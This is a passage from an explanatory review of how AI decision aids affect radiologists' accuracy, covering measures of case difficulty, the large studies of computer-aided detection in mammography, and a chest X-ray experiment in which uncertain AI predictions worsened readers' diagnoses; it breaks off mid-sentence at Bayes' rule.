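| Share of readers who miss it | 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 1 |
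| Expert rating | 7, 9, 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Reading time | 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Density | 2, 6, 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Uncommon type | 3, 4, 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Tool's uncertainty | 5, 7, 8 | 2 | 1 |

In this invented example, the same reader's answers show that the aid harms, helps or makes no difference on hard cases, depending on how difficulty is measured. Cancer 10 is the hardest by errors and expert rating, but readers pass over it faster than any other cancer, and the tool classes it as healthy with the same confidence as it classes cancer 1 as abnormal. Real measures will often agree more than these do about which cases are hard.

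### Item response theory

The share of readers who err is only comparable between cases if the same readers, or equally good ones, read them all. Item response theory, which exam designers use, gets around this by estimating the difficulty of each case and the ability of each reader together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, uses one formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

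The log-odds of a correct answer equal the reader's ability minus the difficulty of the case. A reader whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of getting the case right. The chance is 73% if her ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

Suppose Anna and Ben read the same batch of X-rays, and Anna gets 50% right and Ben 73%. Each then reads a separate batch, and Anna gets 80% right and Ben 60%. Judging by errors alone, Ben's separate batch is moderately harder than Anna's, with 40% wrong against 20%. But Ben is the better reader, as the shared batch shows, so the error rates understate how much harder his separate batch is.

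To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the X-rays within each batch are equally difficult and set the difficulty of the common batch to 0. Anna's ability is then 0, the log-odds of 50%, and Ben's is 1. Anna's 80% on her own batch corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so the difficulty of that batch is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39. Ben's 60% on his corresponds to 0.41, so its difficulty is 1 − 0.41 = 0.59. Anna would get only 1 / (1 + exp(0.59)), or 36%, of Ben's batch right, an error rate of 64%, compared with 20% on her own batch. With real data, a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers at once.

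Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, used this method on 234 X-rays of children's ankles. Their 130 participants ranged from medical students to radiologists. Everyone read the same 20 films and then at least 30 others in random order. The median difficulty was −0.58 for normal films and +0.99 for abnormal ones. A participant with an ability of 0 would get the median normal film right 64% of the time and the median abnormal film 27% of the time. The two groups overlapped considerably, and some normal films were among the hardest. Normal films tended to be harder if the child was younger or had an extra centre of bone growth, so researchers might be able to use these features to sort new films by difficulty.

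Participants got 76% of the normal films right but only 52% of the abnormal ones. Reading time and confidence would not have revealed this gap. Participants took an average of 27 seconds over normal films and 28 over abnormal ones, and were "definitely" sure of 30% and 34% of their answers, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Participants only had to label a normal film correctly, but on an abnormal film they also had to mark the right place. The scale mostly reflects what medical students find hard, because 86 of the 130 participants were students. The model treats ability as fixed, but Boutis and colleagues gave feedback after every film, and participants improved as they went. The 20 common films came first, so they may look harder than they are.

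The method also needs many answers per case. Two studies of school and exam questions set minimums. *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025) required at least 100 responses per question, which excluded 1,425 of its 3,040 stand-alone questions, and *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) required at least 200. Clinical studies rarely have that many readers, and even the UK trial had only 50. If ten of 20 readers miss a cancer, the true share of readers who would miss it could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and no formula can correct for having so few answers.

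The Rasch model assumes that every case separates good readers from poor ones equally sharply. A common extension multiplies the gap between a reader's skill and a case's difficulty by a number for each case, called its discrimination. *AUDITA* (2026) uses this version to place people and AI systems on one scale. This scale still has only one dimension, so any two cases with equal discrimination have the same order of difficulty for everyone. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) therefore discusses models with several kinds of skill, in which a question can be easy for an AI and hard for a person.

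### Hard for people, hard for the AI, or impossible

Povyakalo and colleagues define both a cancer's difficulty for readers and its difficulty for the tool, which is the chance that the tool fails to mark it correctly. For a single case, this chance is either 0 or 1 if the program always gives the same output for the same image. To get a graded score, a researcher has to average over similar cases or over several programs, as with the five networks that classified skin lesions.

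*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to sort cases by how hard they are for humans and for AI, although its data come from a trivia tournament, not a clinical study. Teams of experienced players answered questions on their own and then saw answers from two AI systems. A question counted as harder for humans if the AI's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points above theirs, and harder for AI if the reverse was true. Questions that both sides got right less than 40% of the time counted as hard for both, and the rest as balanced.

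| Category | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Harder for humans | 45% |
| Balanced | 26% |
| Hard for both | 18% |
| Harder for AI | 11% |

The shares do not apply to other tasks, because the question writers tried to exploit the weaknesses of both sides. The shares are also imprecise. The 1,440 team answers cover 420 question parts, an average of between three and four answers per part, so one lucky answer can change a part's human accuracy by more than the 20-point margin.

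These labels are relative, as the ten invented cancers show. Cancer 6 counts as harder for humans because the tool finds it, even though 70% of readers do too. Cancers 7 and 8 count as harder for AI because about half of the readers find them and the tool does not. Only cancers 9 and 10 are hard for both. A decision aid is most valuable on cases that are harder for humans, and readers have the most to lose by following it on cases that are harder for AI.

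*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* gives a clinical example from children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare bone disease. On 86 occasions, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right on 76 of these and the AI on ten. In 52 of the 76, the AI had missed a fracture. The disputed cases were much harder for the AI than for the radiologists, but counting disagreements leaves out the fractures that both missed.

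Gor and colleagues also report a weakness in sorting cases by the AI's confidence. When the available answers conflicted and players went by the AI's stated confidence, they chose correctly little more than half the time.

A case that is hard for both people and AI can still be solvable. The trivia teams sometimes reached the right answer after discussion, although neither they nor the AI systems had it at first. A case is impossible when the evidence in front of the reader does not contain the answer, so whether a case is impossible depends on the evidence as well as the disease. Nine of the Oslo cancers did not show on the ordinary mammograms even in hindsight, but radiologists had found them with tomosynthesis. Of 51 interval cancers, 35 did not show on the ordinary mammogram and 29 did not show on tomosynthesis.

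If every reader misses a cancer, that is only weak evidence that it was impossible to find. If each reader has a 10% chance of finding a cancer, 20 readers will all miss it about 12% of the time. Experts who know where the cancer was found can look again, as the senior readers did with six probably invisible cancers. Their judgment covers only what people can see, and software might still detect a sign that they cannot. Researchers should report these cases separately, because answers on them provide little evidence of how an aid affects detection.

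### Rules for a difficulty analysis

A study should not measure case difficulty with the same readers whose aided and unaided answers it compares. Otherwise regression to the mean can look like an effect of the aid, as may have happened in the UK re-analysis. A study with 40 readers could use 20 to measure difficulty and 20 to test the aid. An option that requires fewer readers is to score each case's difficulty for a given reader from the other readers' unaided answers, so that her own luck cannot affect how the case is classified.

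Researchers should also choose the cut-off between easy and hard before they see the results. In the ten-cancer example, if "hard" means that at least half of readers miss the cancer, the aid makes the reader miss two hard cancers she would otherwise have caught. That number falls to one if the cut-off is 60%, and to zero if it is 80%. Splitting cases into equal thirds, as Tao and colleagues did, avoids this choice, but it labels a third of any set as difficult, even if almost everyone gets those cases right.

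To show that an aid's effect depends on difficulty, a study has to test the difference between its effects on easy and hard cases, which is called an interaction test. Suppose an aid raises accuracy by 4 points on easy cases and 2 points on hard ones, each with a standard error of 1.5. The first gain is statistically significant and the second is not, but the 2-point difference between them has a standard error of about 2.1 and could easily be chance. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* reports an interaction test for chest X-rays. Reading time rose more steeply with the AI's abnormality score when radiologists had the AI (slope 0.089) than when they did not (0.064), and the difference was significant.

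For accuracy, a researcher can add the aid to the Rasch model:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty + aid × (g + h × difficulty)

Here "aid" is 1 with the aid and 0 without it, g is the aid's effect on a case of difficulty 0, and h is the interaction. If g is 0.5 and h is −0.5, the aid helps below a difficulty of 1 and harms above it. The accuracy of a reader with an ability of 1 would go from 73% to 82% on cases of difficulty 0, and from 27% to 18% on cases of difficulty 2. Whether the aid's effect varies with difficulty also depends on the scale. Even if h is 0, a gain of 0.5 in the log-odds adds 12 percentage points where readers are right half the time, but fewer than 4 where they are right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which scale they will use.

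A study should report how its cases differ from those in ordinary practice, including the share that are hard. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* tested readers only on strokes classed as challenging, which made up 932 of the 3,623 in its collection. With AI, readers' sensitivity rose 16 percentage points, from 74.6% to 90.6%. If the AI made no difference to the other three-quarters, the gain over all strokes would be about four points, but the study did not measure whether AI would help or harm readers on those strokes.

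## Computer-aided detection in everyday screening: why large studies found no net benefit

In a laboratory study, researchers choose the cases and can have every reader judge them both with and without CAD. In everyday screening, they can't choose the cases, and a radiologist usually reads each mammogram once, either with CAD or without it. Only about five women in 1,000 have cancer, so researchers need hundreds of thousands of mammograms to learn whether CAD helps in practice, and they know little about how hard any one of them was to read.

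*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD the next year. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

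### Three American studies

The three largest studies all used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammograms to cancer registries. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first two. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) describes the first study and the reactions to it. That study covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities began using CAD in that period, all with the R2 ImageChecker, the tool used in the UK trial.

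After the seven facilities adopted CAD, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and their biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could easily have been due to chance, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton's team estimated that CAD would lead to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer it helped find.

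*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) extended the analysis to more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted CAD. The odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman were lower with CAD (odds ratio 0.87, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.89). The odds of recalling a woman with cancer were about the same (1.06, 0.84 to 1.33). Specificity at the facilities that adopted CAD fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, according to NEJM Clinician. This drop was much smaller than the one in the 2007 study.

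Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, of which radiologists had read 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for readings without CAD and the second is for readings with it. For the two earlier studies, both figures come from the same facilities, before and after they adopted CAD.

| | 2007 study | 2011 study | 2015 study |
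|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer, read with CAD | 156 | 1,013 | 2,520 |
| Specificity | 90.2%, 87.2% | 91.9%, 91.4% | 91.4%, 91.6% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 101, 132 | 84, 89 | 91, 87 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4%, 84.0% | no significant change | 87.3%, 85.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15, 4.20 | no significant change | 4.10, 4.06 |

The changes in specificity and recall were statistically significant in the first two studies but not in the third. None of the changes in sensitivity or in cancers found was significant.

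Lehman and colleagues also separately analyzed the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, 0.29 to 0.97). This means they missed about 17 cancers in 100 with CAD and about 10 in 100 without it, not that they found half as many with CAD. The comparison depends on fewer cancers than the size of the study suggests, because these radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common among those women as among all the women whose mammograms were read without CAD, about 226 of them had it, and the six-point gap amounts to about 14 cancers. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

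These results did not stop clinics from using CAD. By 2016, more than 92% of American facilities offering digital mammography had a CAD system, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*

### One reader with CAD against two readers

In Britain, where two people read every mammogram, the practical question was whether CAD could replace one of them. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues tested this in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to two readers, one reader with CAD, or both regimens, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly every woman had her mammogram read both ways, so the researchers could compare the two results.

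The two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and the single reader with CAD found 198. The two readers recalled 3.4% of women and the single reader with CAD recalled 3.9%, a difference of about 140 among the 28,204 women whose mammograms were read both ways. James, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *Mammographic Features of Breast Cancers at Single Reading with Computer-aided Detection*, report that both regimens recalled 170 of the 227 cancers. The two readers therefore found 29 cancers that the single reader with CAD missed, and missed 28 that the single reader with CAD found, so the regimens disagreed on a quarter of the cancers.

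One reader with CAD and two readers may also be better at finding different types of cancer. AuntMinnie's *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities* (2010) reports that one reader with CAD did better on cancers that appeared as asymmetric densities, while two readers did better on distortions of the surrounding tissue. Only 6% of the cancers, about 14, were distortions, so this is weak evidence about any one type.

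The trial does not show that CAD helps a single reader, because no group of women had one reader without CAD. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that CAD could improve single reading, but this follows only if two readers would have found more cancers than one. That assumption is reasonable, but the trial is too imprecise to support much more. The two regimens gave different results for 57 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from about seven points worse for the reader with CAD to about six points better. The real effect of CAD on one reader could be much smaller than this margin of error. The 227 cancers also exclude any that both regimens missed, so the reported sensitivities of about 87% are too high.

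An American study by Matthew Gromet, described in Imaging Technology News, came closer to comparing single reading with and without CAD. It covered 231,221 mammograms at a practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, and compared 118,808 read once with CAD against the first of two readings of the other 112,413. Sensitivity was higher with CAD, and recalls rose slightly. In *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, Yee presents this result as a rebuttal of Fenton's 2007 study. But the two groups were different women, and a first reader who knows that a colleague will look next may read differently from someone working alone.

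### Two thousand false prompts per thousand women

Useful CAD marks are very rare in screening. Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher then at the University of Chicago, estimated that for every 1,000 women screened, a radiologist sees about 2,000 false marks and perhaps one correct mark on a cancer the radiologist would otherwise have missed (Yeager, *In CAD We Trust?*).

Even this may be optimistic. Suppose five of the 1,000 women have cancer and the radiologist finds four without help. In the UK trial, the tool marked only 42% of the cancers that readers missed unaided. At that rate, it would mark 0.42 missed cancers per 1,000 women, with about 4,700 false prompts for each useful one. A radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year would see about two useful prompts and 10,000 false ones each year.

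False prompts can easily account for the lower specificity. In the 2007 study, recalls rose by 31 per 1,000 women, which would happen if radiologists acted on about one false prompt in 65. In the 2011 study, recalls rose by five per 1,000, which would happen if they acted on only one in 400. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of the 2007 study, told Ridley that false hits had caused the drop in accuracy.

The loss of specificity had disappeared by the 2015 study. The studies differ in too many ways to be sure why, but radiologists may have become better at dismissing prompts. That would not make CAD useful, because a reader who dismisses nearly every prompt will also dismiss the rare one that matters. According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks even in Freer and Ulissey's early study, whose results were among the most favourable to CAD.

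### Correct prompts that readers dismiss

Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, measured how often radiologists ignore correct CAD prompts. Eight radiologists read 300 film mammograms with and without CAD. Of these, 66 contained a cancer that had been missed in the clinic, and 234 were normal. On average, the radiologists ignored 71% of the correct prompts. With CAD, their sensitivity rose by 9.9% and their callback rate by 12.1%.

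The share may be this high because these cancers were hard. In the UK trial, readers reversed nearly half of their misses when the tool correctly marked the cancer. But that set included many easier cancers, and some of the reversals would have happened without the tool.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a study of interval cancers, suggests that CAD is also weaker on subtle cancers. Nineteen radiologists read the earlier screening mammograms of 31 women with interval cancers, mixed with 89 negative mammograms. CAD marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers classed as missed at screening, but only five of the 20 that had shown minimal signs. It also marked 82% of the negative mammograms. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, and false recalls rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

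Combining these figures with those from the UK trial gives a rough prediction for screening. Radiologists miss one cancer per 1,000 women. The tool marks 42% of these missed cancers, and radiologists act on 29% of those marks. Using the tool would therefore find 0.12 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one per 8,000, and raise sensitivity from 80% to about 82.5%.

The first two studies could easily have missed a gain of that size. The 2007 study estimated that detecting a change in sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, but only about 31,000 of its own were read that way. The confidence interval in the 2011 study is consistent with a rise in sensitivity from 80% to 84%. The 2015 study is harder to reconcile with such a gain. The same calculation predicts a gain of about 1.6 points over its unaided sensitivity of 87.3%, but the upper limit of its confidence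 interval for the odds ratio is 1.10, which corresponds to a gain of only one point. Dismissed prompts and shared errors therefore explain why CAD helps so little, but they don't fully explain its apparent lack of any benefit.

### Losses on cancers the tool leaves unmarked

If CAD also makes radiologists miss some cancers, those misses could cancel the small gain, as Povyakalo and colleagues argued for the UK trial. Lehman offered the same explanation for the results of the 107 radiologists. "It may be that radiologists reading with CAD are overly dependent on the technology", she said in Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), and suggested that they ignore suspicious areas it has not marked. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and others in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible cancer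 without calcifications abnormal if CAD had not marked it.

There are only hints of such losses in the screening data. In the 2015 study, interval cancers were slightly more common after readings with CAD, at 0.76 per 1,000 mammograms against 0.62, but the adjusted difference was not significant (odds ratio 1.14, 0.87 to 1.50). If a radiologist reads the images first and keeps her own findings, as the rules require, an image without CAD marks cannot make her miss a cancer she has already noticed. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Fenton and colleagues suggested that radiologists in everyday practice may follow these rules less strictly than those in a formal trial.

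### More early disease but no more invasive cancer

In all three studies, CAD seemed to increase the detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, but not of invasive cancer, which has spread into the surrounding breast tissue.

| Study | Measure | DCIS | Invasive cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Found per 1,000, before and after CAD | 1.17, 1.57 | 2.98, 2.63 |
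| 2011 | Odds ratio for sensitivity | 1.55 (0.83 to 2.91) | 0.96 (0.75 to 1.24) |
| 2015 | Odds ratio for detection | 1.39 (1.03 to 1.87) | 0.92 (0.77 to 1.08) |

Only the 2015 result for DCIS is significant, and the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks because they share a data source and overlap in time. A likely reason for the pattern is that DCIS often shows up as calcifications, which CAD marks well. In the raw counts of the 2015 study, radiologists found about 18 more cases of DCIS and about 15 fewer invasive cancers per 100,000 mammograms with CAD than without it, so the total hardly changed.

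DCIS also distorts measured sensitivity. These studies count a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnoses it within a year of a normal result. DCIS seldom causes symptoms, so a missed case usually goes undetected until a later screening and isn't counted. But each extra case that CAD finds counts as a detected cancer, so sensitivity can rise even if radiologists miss as many invasive cancers as before. In the 2007 study, DCIS made up 26% of the cancers before the seven facilities had CAD and 34% afterwards. If the mix had stayed the same, sensitivity would have risen by about 2.5 points instead of 3.6.

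Part of the dispute was whether finding extra DCIS is a benefit. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Ridley that most cases would progress to invasive disease, so finding them early was an advance. Fenton replied that many might grow too slowly to ever cause the woman problems, or would be found on a later mammogram anyway. These data cannot settle the question, because that would require following the women for many years. The downsides appear sooner. In a later study by Fenton, described in AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, women whose mammograms were read with CAD had higher odds of a further diagnostic mammogram (odds ratio 1.28) and of a biopsy (1.10).

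### The dispute over before-and-after comparisons

CAD's defenders objected that Fenton's 2007 study had compared groups that were not alike. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist, told Ridley that the radiologists using CAD had less experience and were still learning to respond to its marks, and that their patients were at lower risk of cancer. Andy Smith of Hologic, which owned the maker of the tool, said the conclusions could be wrong unless the two groups of women were identical.

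Fenton partly answered these objections. The seven facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months, the results barely changed when his team left out the first three months, and the effects did not fade over time. The study also compared the same facilities before and after they adopted CAD. But regression to the mean is possible here too, because the seven started with a higher specificity than the facilities that never bought CAD, 90.2% against 89.2%. Regression to the mean could explain one of the three points of specificity they then lost, but not why they ended up two points below the other facilities.

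AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) reports a more fundamental objection, which Nishikawa raised at a conference. He argued that comparing cancer detection rates between periods cannot show whether CAD works. Suppose 100 new cancers appear each year, radiologists miss 20 but always find them the next year, and CAD then halves the misses.

| | Cancers present | Found | Missed |
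|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Each later year | 110 | 100 | 10 |

The number of cancers found rises for one year after CAD is introduced and then returns to its previous level, because CAD has already caught some of the cancers that would otherwise have been found in the next round. Radiologists are still finding cancers earlier, but the detection rate no longer reflects this. Nishikawa concluded that studies of CAD should measure the size and stage of the cancers instead.

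This is a strong objection to the flat detection rates in the table of American studies. It also weakens the evidence on sensitivity, because these studies would not count a cancer as missed if a radiologist found it at the next annual screening. But Fenton and colleagues examined size and stage in 2011. According to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011), invasive cancers were no more likely to be stage I with CAD (odds ratio 0.97) or to measure 15 mm or less (0.92). If CAD were finding many invasive cancers a year earlier, both odds ratios should have been above 1.

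Nishikawa preferred studies in which the radiologist records an opinion without CAD, then looks at the marks and records a second opinion on the same woman. The report of his talk gives two averages for the increase in cancers found in such studies, 5.3% and 9.3%, compared with less than 2% when periods with and without CAD were compared. The best-known study of this kind, by Freer and Ulissey, included nearly 13,000 women and found 49 cancers with CAD instead of 41 without it, an increase of 19.5%.

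Nishikawa acknowledged that in these sequential studies, a radiologist who knows she will get a second look may hurry the first, which makes the aid look better than it is. He also noted that she may read more carefully than usual because the study will record what she misses, which makes the aid look worse. Gilbert's team had discouraged hurrying by withholding CAD in a small share of cases, so that radiologists could not count on it.

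A sequential study is also poor at detecting hindered decisions. The radiologist records her opinion before she sees the marks, and the rules forbid her to drop a finding because the tool left it unmarked. If she overlooks a cancer because she expects help, it is missing from her first opinion. The study then counts a gain if the tool marks the cancer and records nothing if it doesn't. Some of the difference between the two kinds of study may therefore be harm that only comparisons between separate groups of mammograms can detect.

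### How far the 2015 study answers the defenders

Lehman and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that radiologists needed time to learn to use CAD. They left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and found no difference in any measure, though they did not publish those figures. They also studied digital mammograms, which removed any noise from scanning film into a computer.

Lehman and colleagues compared the performance of 107 radiologists with and without CAD. This controls for differences in skill between radiologists, but not for differences between the women screened. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so the mammograms they read without it were a small and possibly unusual share. Lehman and colleagues explain that some radiologists worked at one site with CAD and another without. They concede that radiologists may have used CAD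 more for difficult mammograms, which would lower their sensitivity with CAD even if it did no harm.

Across the whole study, the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had been screened more recently. Of the mammograms read with CAD, 73% came a year after the previous one, compared with 58% of those read without it. In the 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% for women screened about a year earlier and 88% for those screened about two years earlier, presumably because their cancers had longer to grow. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for the time since the last mammogram, and the odds ratio for sensitivity across all radiologists was still 0.81, though not significantly below 1. But their listed adjustments for the 107 radiologists do not include the year of the examination. If many of the unaided readings date from before a site bought CAD, that analysis is partly another before-and-after comparison.

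The study is good evidence that CAD did not raise sensitivity by much in ordinary American practice, whether or not the readers were used to it, but weak evidence that CAD lowered sensitivity. None of these studies randomly assigned women to one reader with CAD or one reader without it, which would have dealt with the remaining objections.

### Explanations that the data cannot separate

Breast density is the nearest thing to a measure of case difficulty in the 2015 study.

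| Breast density | Found per 1,000 without CAD | Found per 1,000 with CAD | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely fat | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.58 (0.33 to 1.03) |
| Scattered dense tissue | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.86 (0.69 to 1.07) |
| Mostly dense | 3.9 | 4.5 | 1.11 (0.86 to 1.44) |
| Extremely dense | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.72 (0.46 to 6.34) |

None of the four differences is significant, and Lehman and colleagues report no effect in any subgroup. But the odds ratios rise steadily with density, and a rough trend test across the four rows gives a p-value of about 0.02. This trend would mean that CAD helped more in denser breasts, which are harder to read, whereas the UK re-analysis found the reverse. The evidence for it is weak because density was missing for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD and 14% of those read with it. Detection rates also depend on how many women have cancer as well as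 on how many cancers the radiologist finds, and density is only loosely related to which cancers readers miss.

No study recorded what a radiologist would have said about the same mammogram without CAD, or how many of her colleagues would have missed the cancer, so very different situations can produce the same recorded result. The next table shows three invented clinics, each with 1,000 cancers.

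| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found without CAD | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Missed cancers that the tool marks | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Marked cancers that readers then recall | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Cancers that readers now miss because of the tool | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Found with CAD | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Sensitivity is 80% in every clinic, but the remedies differ. Clinic A needs a tool that marks the cancers its readers miss. Clinic B needs its readers to take correct prompts more seriously. In clinic C, the same advice might lead readers to find more of the cancers the tool marks but miss more of those it doesn't.

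Fenton's team had no way to tell such clinics apart, because they had no record of the individual prompts and assumed that radiologists used CAD on every mammogram once a facility had adopted it. Nishikawa suggested to Yeager that facilities review every cancer they had missed and check whether CAD had marked it. This review would distinguish clinic A from clinic B with little extra work, because the missed cancers and the marks already exist. Recognising clinic C would also require unaided readings of the same mammograms.

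## Chest X-rays: help when the AI is sure, harm when it is not

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a newer kind of aid, AI predictions for chest X-rays. In it, 227 radiologists diagnosed patients from a set of 324 past cases at Stanford, sometimes with the predictions and sometimes without. The experiment could therefore compare aided and unaided readings of the same images, which the screening studies could not.

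The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of a list of findings, without marking the image. The radiologists also gave probabilities, using a slider, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood) and an abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest.

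### An AI more accurate than most of the radiologists

In the largest of three designs, 159 radiologists each assessed 60 different patients: 15 with the X-ray alone, 15 with the AI's predictions added, 15 with the patient's clinical history added, and 15 with both added. In the second design, 33 radiologists in Vietnam assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before seeing the same patient again. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

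Most chest findings have no definitive test, so five chest specialists judged every case. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. A "right" answer in this experiment is therefore one that agrees with the specialists. The main results held when the researchers kept only the cases where the specialists' verdict was clear.

The AI's area under the curve was 0.85. This is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a patient with the finding than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's unaided answer and the AI's prediction reached 0.88, so the radiologists had information that the AI's prediction missed.

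Showing the radiologists the AI's predictions moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average brought them no closer to the specialists' verdict. Clinical history reduced the average distance from that verdict by 4%.

### Small gains on most readings, larger losses on the rest

Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the cases by the AI's predicted probability of a finding. When it was close to zero, radiologists who saw the prediction agreed more with the specialists. When it was in the middle of the range, they agreed less and made more wrong decisions. The AI rarely gave a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where it was confident that a finding was present.

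Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists from the first two designs and all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. They measured error, for both the AI and the radiologists, as the distance between the probability given and the specialists' average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| AI's error | Effect of the AI on the radiologists' error |
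|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points smaller |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 points larger |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 points larger |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 points larger |
| Over 80 | 16.8 points larger (9.4 to 24.3) |

The AI's error was under 20 points in 176,130 of about 215,100 readings, or 82%. An average loss of about three points on the other 18% would cancel the gain, and the losses in the table are roughly that size.

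Uncertainty and error partly overlap, since a prediction of 50% is 50 points off whether the answer is a clear yes or a clear no. The direction of the error also mattered. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too low still reduced the radiologists' error by 2.7 points, while predictions too high by the same amount increased it by 2.9. Perhaps the radiologists' own estimates tended to be too high, so low predictions corrected them. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental mechanism from these figures, because the AI's error varies with the kind of case.

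These losses should not arise just because some cases are hard for both the AI and radiologists, since they are measured against other readings of the same cases without the AI. But radiologists may be unusually easy to sway on the cases the AI gets wrong. Yu and colleagues suggest testing this by showing radiologists artificially chosen predictions.

### Hard for the AI or hard for the radiologist

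A prediction in the middle of the range is a sign that the case is hard for the AI. Unaided radiologists did better than the AI on these cases, and seeing its predictions made the radiologists do worse. When the cases are sorted instead by the probability the radiologist gave without the AI, the AI helped where she had been unsure and did harm where she had been confident that the finding was absent.

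This changes how to read the UK mammography results. Povyakalo and colleagues reported harm on cancers that were hard for readers, but the tool had marked only four of the 15, so they were hard for the tool too. In the chest X-ray experiment, the harm came on cases that were hard for the AI, and radiologists gained on cases they were unsure about.

The evidence from sorting cases by the radiologists' unaided answers is weaker, because the same answers serve as the comparison, so regression to the mean would produce some of the same pattern. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, because the prediction does not depend on chance variation in the radiologist's answers. The Vietnamese radiologists read every case twice without the AI, once with the clinical history and once without, so one reading could be used to sort the cases and the other as the comparison.

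Yu and colleagues show how regression to the mean can mislead. When they measured radiologists' skill and gain from the AI on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more, and the link was highly significant. When they measured skill on one set of cases and gain on another, the link was no longer significant. The same flaw is suspected in the UK re-analysis, where the six most able readers seemed to do worse with decision support. Years of experience, chest specialisation and familiarity with AI tools also did not predict who gained. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2026 study by Daniel Martin found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

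### Counting the same evidence twice

More information should not make a careful decision-maker worse on average, since she can always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues' explanation for the harm is that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as a separate opinion, although both opinions come largely from the same X-ray. Economists call this correlation neglect. (Agarwal and colleagues use a broader term, signal dependence neglect.)

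Bayes' rule shows what goes wrong. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. If two pieces of evidence are independent, then

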